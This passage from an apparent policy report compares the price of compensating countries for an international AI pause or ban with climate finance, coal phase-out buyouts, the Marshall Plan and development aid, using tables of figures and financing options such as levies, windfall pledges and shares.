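The $59 billion a year that might satisfy the countries without frontier laboratories is about twice what rich countries gave developing countries in climate grants in 2024. Climate finance is a better guide than the ozone fund to what donors will pay when the sums are large, because governments have argued since 2009 over how much to give.

### Climate needs, promises and payments

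Emerging and developing economies would have to invest about $2.2 trillion a year for the rest of this decade, and $2.8 trillion a year in the early 2030s, to be on course for net-zero emissions. *The economic case for climate finance at scale* (Bolton, Kleinnijenhuis and Zettelmeyer, 2024) reports these figures from the International Energy Agency and the International Finance Corporation. Much of that money would come from the countries themselves. Down To Earth's *Rich nations finally delivered on $100 billion climate finance pledge in 2022* cites an expert estimate that developing countries other than China need $1 trillion a year from abroad by 2030. Developing countries' own plans imply $455 to $584 billion a year, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), but that total covers only the needs they have priced.

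The promises are smaller. In 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. In 2024, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035 and called for $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources. By comparison, *The Roadmap to $1.3 Trillion in Climate Finance* (Silverwood-Cope, 2026) estimates that roughly $200 billion reached developing countries in 2025.

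Rich countries met their first climate finance goal, $100 billion a year, two years late. OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) gives totals of $115.9 billion for 2022, $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024. How much of the 2024 total counts as a payment depends on the measure.

| Climate finance from rich to developing countries in 2024 | $ billion |
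|---|---|
| Official total | 136.7 |
| Public money only | 101.6 |
| Public money traced as paid | 60.4 |
| Oxfam's estimate of the "true value" | 33–45 |
| Grants | 29 |

The official total includes $30.5 billion of private investment that public money helped to attract, and $4.6 billion of export credits. The rest is mostly commitments. Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026), in *The Climate Finance Files*, matched commitments to payments and could trace only $60.4 billion. Donors have committed between $13 and $16 billion of the missing $41 billion and should pay it in later years. Another $11.9 billion doesn't appear in the donors' own project records.

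Loans made up 67 percent of public climate finance in 2024 and grants 29 percent, according to Argus Media. Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by around $100 billion* (2026) counts only the part of each loan that amounts to a gift, and also marks down projects that have little to do with the climate. Oxfam campaigns for more aid and has a reason to prefer a low figure, but an AI fund should count loans the same way, because a government that borrows $1 billion on market terms and repays it has received almost no compensation for what it gave up.

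The $300 billion goal is therefore a much weaker precedent than its size suggests. If grants made up the same share of the goal as of the 2024 total, they would come to about $65 billion, only slightly more than the middle estimate for countries without frontier laboratories.

Global climate finance was larger still, averaging $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, according to Climate Solutions News' *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (2026). It is not a precedent for a compensation fund, because the total includes what countries and companies invest at home.

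### Donors in 2026

Governments have pledged much less for the next few years. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, puts public pledges at $11.7 billion a year, down from about $40 billion. The fall is partly due to timing, because most of the old pledges expired in 2025 and Germany, France and Japan have yet to announce new ones. But the United States has withdrawn from international climate efforts, and Britain is the only major donor with a new multi-year pledge. Rivera and colleagues find that 64 percent of governments' direct climate finance in 2024 came from countries that have since cut their aid budgets or plan to. The World Bank has also dropped its target of devoting 45 percent of its funding to the climate.

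At COP31, the UN climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, governments failed to reach consensus on the main political decision, the "Antalya Pact", as Stiell (2026) acknowledges in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*. The draft had expressed concern about the gap between needs and finance. Governments did agree on narrower matters, such as the arrangements for a fund that helps countries adapt, and the $300 billion goal still stands. Decisions at these conferences need the consent of nearly 200 governments, so the failure is only weak evidence about what a small group of willing donors could raise for AI.

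The Global Environment Facility, which pays for projects under several environmental treaties, shows what such donors will give in a bad year. In June, Global Government Forum's *Countries approve US$3.9bn funding package for environmental projects worldwide* (2026) put pledges for its current four-year round at about $3.9 billion. New money from Denmark and South Korea at COP31 brought the total to over $4.5 billion, according to Global Environment Facility's *Governments announce additional $200 million to GEF family of funds at COP31*. That total is a little over $1.1 billion a year, and is still less than the $5.3 billion that donors pledged for the previous round.

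The existing funds are also small. Eckstein (2026), in *Multilateral climate funds*, reports that all the UN climate funds together paid out about $1.82 billion in 2022. Even the low estimate for countries without frontier laboratories, $15 billion a year, is about eight times that.

### A calculated price for ending coal

*The Great Carbon Arbitrage* (Adrian, Bolton and Kleinnijenhuis, 2022) estimates in detail what the world would spend and gain from one very large buyout, paying to phase out coal. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that the victims of pollution can come out ahead by paying the polluter to stop.

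The calculation compares two paths for coal production up to 2100, one under current policies and one consistent with net-zero emissions by 2050. The second path burns 624 billion fewer tonnes of coal and avoids 1,426 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Adrian and colleagues value each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided at $80, a low estimate of the damage it would do. They then subtract the profits that coal companies lose and the investment in wind and solar power to replace the lost energy.

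| Phasing out coal | $ trillion |
|---|---|
| Damage avoided | 114.04 |
| Investment in wind and solar | −28.98 |
| Lost coal profits | −0.05 |
| **Net gain** | **85.01** |

The gain disappears only if a tonne of carbon dioxide does less than about $20 of damage. The gain is more sensitive to what replaces the coal. If natural gas supplied a third of the energy, the gain would fall to $6 trillion, and if gas supplied all of it, the world would lose $62 trillion.

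The calculation also makes the gain look larger by discounting the costs by 2.8 percent a year but not the benefits. The $114 trillion is the number of tonnes multiplied by $80, so a tonne avoided in 2090 counts as much as one avoided in 2024. A higher discount rate therefore raises the gain, to $95 trillion at 5 percent. Leaving the benefits undiscounted is defensible only if the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide grows at about the discount rate.

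Adrian and colleagues reported a lower gain, $77.89 trillion, in an earlier version that valued a tonne at $75. The 2024 update by Bolton and colleagues has almost the same net gain, $78 trillion, but only by coincidence, since it uses $80 a tonne and raises the cost to $36 trillion.

The $29 trillion cost of ending coal is close to RAND's $32 trillion for an American ban on autonomous AI, but ending coal would be far easier to finance. Nearly all of the $29 trillion would pay for wind and solar farms, which earn money by selling electricity. Private investors could therefore supply most of it, and Adrian and colleagues think governments would need to contribute only $50 to $200 billion a year. Restraint on AI produces nothing to sell, so the whole sum would have to come from taxpayers or donors.

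Bolton and colleagues explain why nobody has struck the bargain, even though the world stands to gain so much from it. A country that closes its coal plants pays the full cost but gets only its own share of the benefit, which for Brazil is less than 3 percent. Rich countries would gain more than the roughly 0.3 percent of annual output they would pay, but each would rather the others paid. Donors also want control over how recipients spend the money, while recipients won't give up coal until they are sure that enough money is coming. An AI fund would face the same three obstacles, even if its members agreed that restraint was worth the price.

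### What governments have paid to end coal

*Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues) adds up the compensation that governments plan for coal regions, companies and workers. The total is $209 billion, a little over half of it from abroad. This includes $98 billion for Indonesia and Vietnam, of which donors had initially committed only $16 billion. Counting only the committed money for those two countries would lower the total to about $127 billion.

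That is still much more than the coal profits at stake. Adrian and colleagues calculate that coal companies worldwide would lose only $50 billion, because they assume a profit of just 34 cents per tonne. Governments plan to spend about four times as much in countries that have only 16 percent of the world's coal power. Some of this money pays for renewable energy, but of the part that Nacke and colleagues could break down, most goes to regional development and less than a quarter to coal companies. Governments evidently have to satisfy many people besides the owners. An AI agreement could bring similar claims from towns that were counting on a data centre, and a calculation based on company profits would leave those claims out.

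The plans also suggest a limit. No country spends more than 0.1 percent of its output a year on compensation from its own funds, and the total including foreign money never exceeds 0.6 percent. For the United States, 0.1 percent would be about $31 billion a year. Nacke and colleagues estimate that offering China and India similar terms would cost as much as all the world's development aid.

Much of the foreign money comes through Just Energy Transition Partnerships, in which rich countries finance a coal-dependent country's move to cleaner energy. Indonesia's is nominally worth $21.4 billion. By February 2026, Indonesia had disbursed about $3.5 billion from the partnership and a second, much smaller scheme, according to AKP's *Indonesia disburses 3.5 billion USD from international funds for green economy projects* (2026). The deal has not yet retired any coal plants. The Jakarta Post's *The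 broken promise of coal transition finance* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Indonesia abandoned plans to close Cirebon-1, the coal plant that was meant to be the deal's centrepiece.

South Africa's partnership has moved faster, though unevenly. *Unprepared projects hold back climate finance* (Molelekwa, 2026) reports that donors had allocated $5.8 billion of nearly $14 billion by May 2026. Germany had allocated all of its $2.68 billion, while Spain had allocated $3 million of its $2.28 billion. The manager in charge of the financing blames a lack of well-prepared projects, not a lack of capital. An AI fund that paid cash for compliance would avoid this problem because it wouldn't need projects, but donors would have less say over where their money went.

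### Larger sums

Governments have given more money when they thought their security depended on it. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, mostly as grants, to rebuild its economies and limit Soviet influence. That was a little over 1 percent of American output each year. The same share today would be about $340 billion a year, compared with about $210 billion in development aid worldwide in 2024. But the plan lasted only four years, and Europeans spent much of the money on American goods.

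World military spending was about $2.7 trillion in 2024. This is a very generous upper bound for a compensation fund, since governments spend nearly all of it on their own forces and would be reluctant to send it to a rival. But if they came to see AI as a threat on the scale of war, they might divert some of it. A tenth would be $270 billion a year.

Private investors are already spending more than that on AI. Early in 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) planned to invest about $650 billion during the year, mostly in data centres. They expect to earn that money back, but they couldn't expect the same from money put into a fund for restraint. Even if restraint cancelled some of this spending, the money would still belong to the companies and their shareholders.

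### Paying for restraint out of AI

The AI industry is an obvious source of money, but restraint would reduce the revenue available to tax. In the investor's model of a two-year pause, a 5 percent levy on AI revenue would raise $60 billion in 2029, compared with $120 billion without the pause. The $60 billion would just cover the middle estimate for countries without frontier laboratories, but compensating the United States for a lasting ban would take more than twice the industry's entire revenue.

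The problem gets worse as the limits get stricter. If an agreement removes a share *d* of AI revenue and a levy on the remainder has to replace all of it, the rate must be

levy = *d* / (1 − *d*)

An agreement that removed 10 percent of revenue would need a levy of 11 percent. One that removed half would need a levy of 100 percent, and a levy could not finance anything stricter. The formula overstates what the companies would need, since their costs would fall too, but it leaves out their customers' losses.

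A windfall commitment is a company's promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Companies can make one easily because it costs them nothing unless they earn such profits. If a company pledged 20 percent of its annual profits above $500 billion and earned $800 billion, it would owe $60 billion. Under a lasting ban, its profits would probably never pass $500 billion, so the fund would probably get nothing. A pause would only postpone the windfall, so the fund could borrow against the pledge in the meantime. Lenders would charge a high rate for the risk that the profits never came, and they would have a financial interest in ending the pause early.

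Shares have the advantage of being worth something now. At Anthropic's offer price and the valuation OpenAI most recently sought, a tenth of both companies would be worth about $275 billion. A fund that held those shares and spent 4 percent of its assets a year could pay out $11 billion annually. If a pause cut the value of the shares by 69 percent, as in the investor's model, the yearly payment would fall to $3.4 billion. The fund could protect itself by selling the shares before the pause, but a sale that large would probably lower the price, especially if investors guessed the reason.

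Governments could raise the $59 billion for countries without frontier laboratories through ordinary taxes on the whole economy, since it is only 0.05 percent of world output. The fund would then not need the AI industry to keep growing.

### Price against capacity

The table puts both sides in billions of dollars a year, with prices in bold. For a ban or a delay, the prices cover only lost income, spread over twenty years at RAND's discount rate of 8 percent. These prices don't include strategic value or subtract anything for lower risk.

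| | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Ozone fund, 2027–2029 | 0.23 |
| Payments by UN climate funds, 2022 | 1.8 |
| Climate grants, 2024 | 29 |
| **Payments to countries without frontier laboratories** | **59** |
| Public climate finance traced as paid, 2024 | 60 |
| Development aid, 2024 | 210 |
| **Three-month delay for the US, counting only AI's extra growth** | **280** |
| Climate finance goal for 2035 | 300 |
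| Marshall Plan, as the same share of US output today | 340 |
| **Three-month delay for the US, at RAND's $1.4 trillion a month** | **430** |
| Planned investment by four technology companies, 2026 | 650 |
| World military spending, 2024 | 2,700 |
| **Lasting ban for the US, at RAND's $32 trillion** | **3,300** |
| **Lasting ban for the US and China, at 2025 output** | **6,100** |

Fully compensating the United States for a lasting ban would take about 11 times the $300 billion climate goal and 14,000 times the ozone fund's yearly budget. Much of the climate goal will be met through loans and private investment, so the climate grants made in 2024 are a fairer comparison. The compensation would be about 110 times as large as those grants. If every other country contributed in proportion to its output, each would pay 3.7 percent of its output a year for twenty years. That is more than three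 times the share of output that the United States spent on the Marshall Plan, and the payments would last five times as long.

Payments to countries without frontier laboratories are affordable by comparison. Estimates range from $15 to $167 billion a year, and even the highest is less than donors already spend on development aid. But nearly all of that aid has other purposes, and the recipients would object if donors relabelled it as compensation.

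The price of a three-month delay is among the largest transfers that governments have made or promised. If donors spread it over twenty years, the United States would have to trust them to keep paying long after it had finished its three-month part of the deal, and their record on climate finance is not reassuring. The fund could instead borrow the money and pay at once. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation already does this for vaccines, on a much smaller scale, by selling bonds backed by donors' long-term pledges. Donors' annual payments would then depend on the fund's borrowing rate. At 5 percent, a $4.2 trillion payment would cost them about $340 billion a year instead of $430 billion.

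For a lasting ban, a lower discount rate also seems to lower the yearly cost, but only if the total stays fixed. The next table shows the yearly cost of paying off RAND's $32 trillion at different rates, then the loss recalculated at each rate using the simplified median case. Amounts are in trillions of dollars.

| Discount rate (percent) | Yearly payment if the total stays at 32 | Loss recalculated at this rate | Yearly payment for the recalculated loss |
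|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 170 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 131 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 91 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 59 | 7.9 |

A lower rate reduces the interest in each instalment but gives more weight to the distant gains from AI. The second effect is stronger, so the yearly payment rises as the rate falls. If a donor argued for 3 percent to reduce the instalments, the United States would use the same rate to value what it was giving up, and the donor would pay more.
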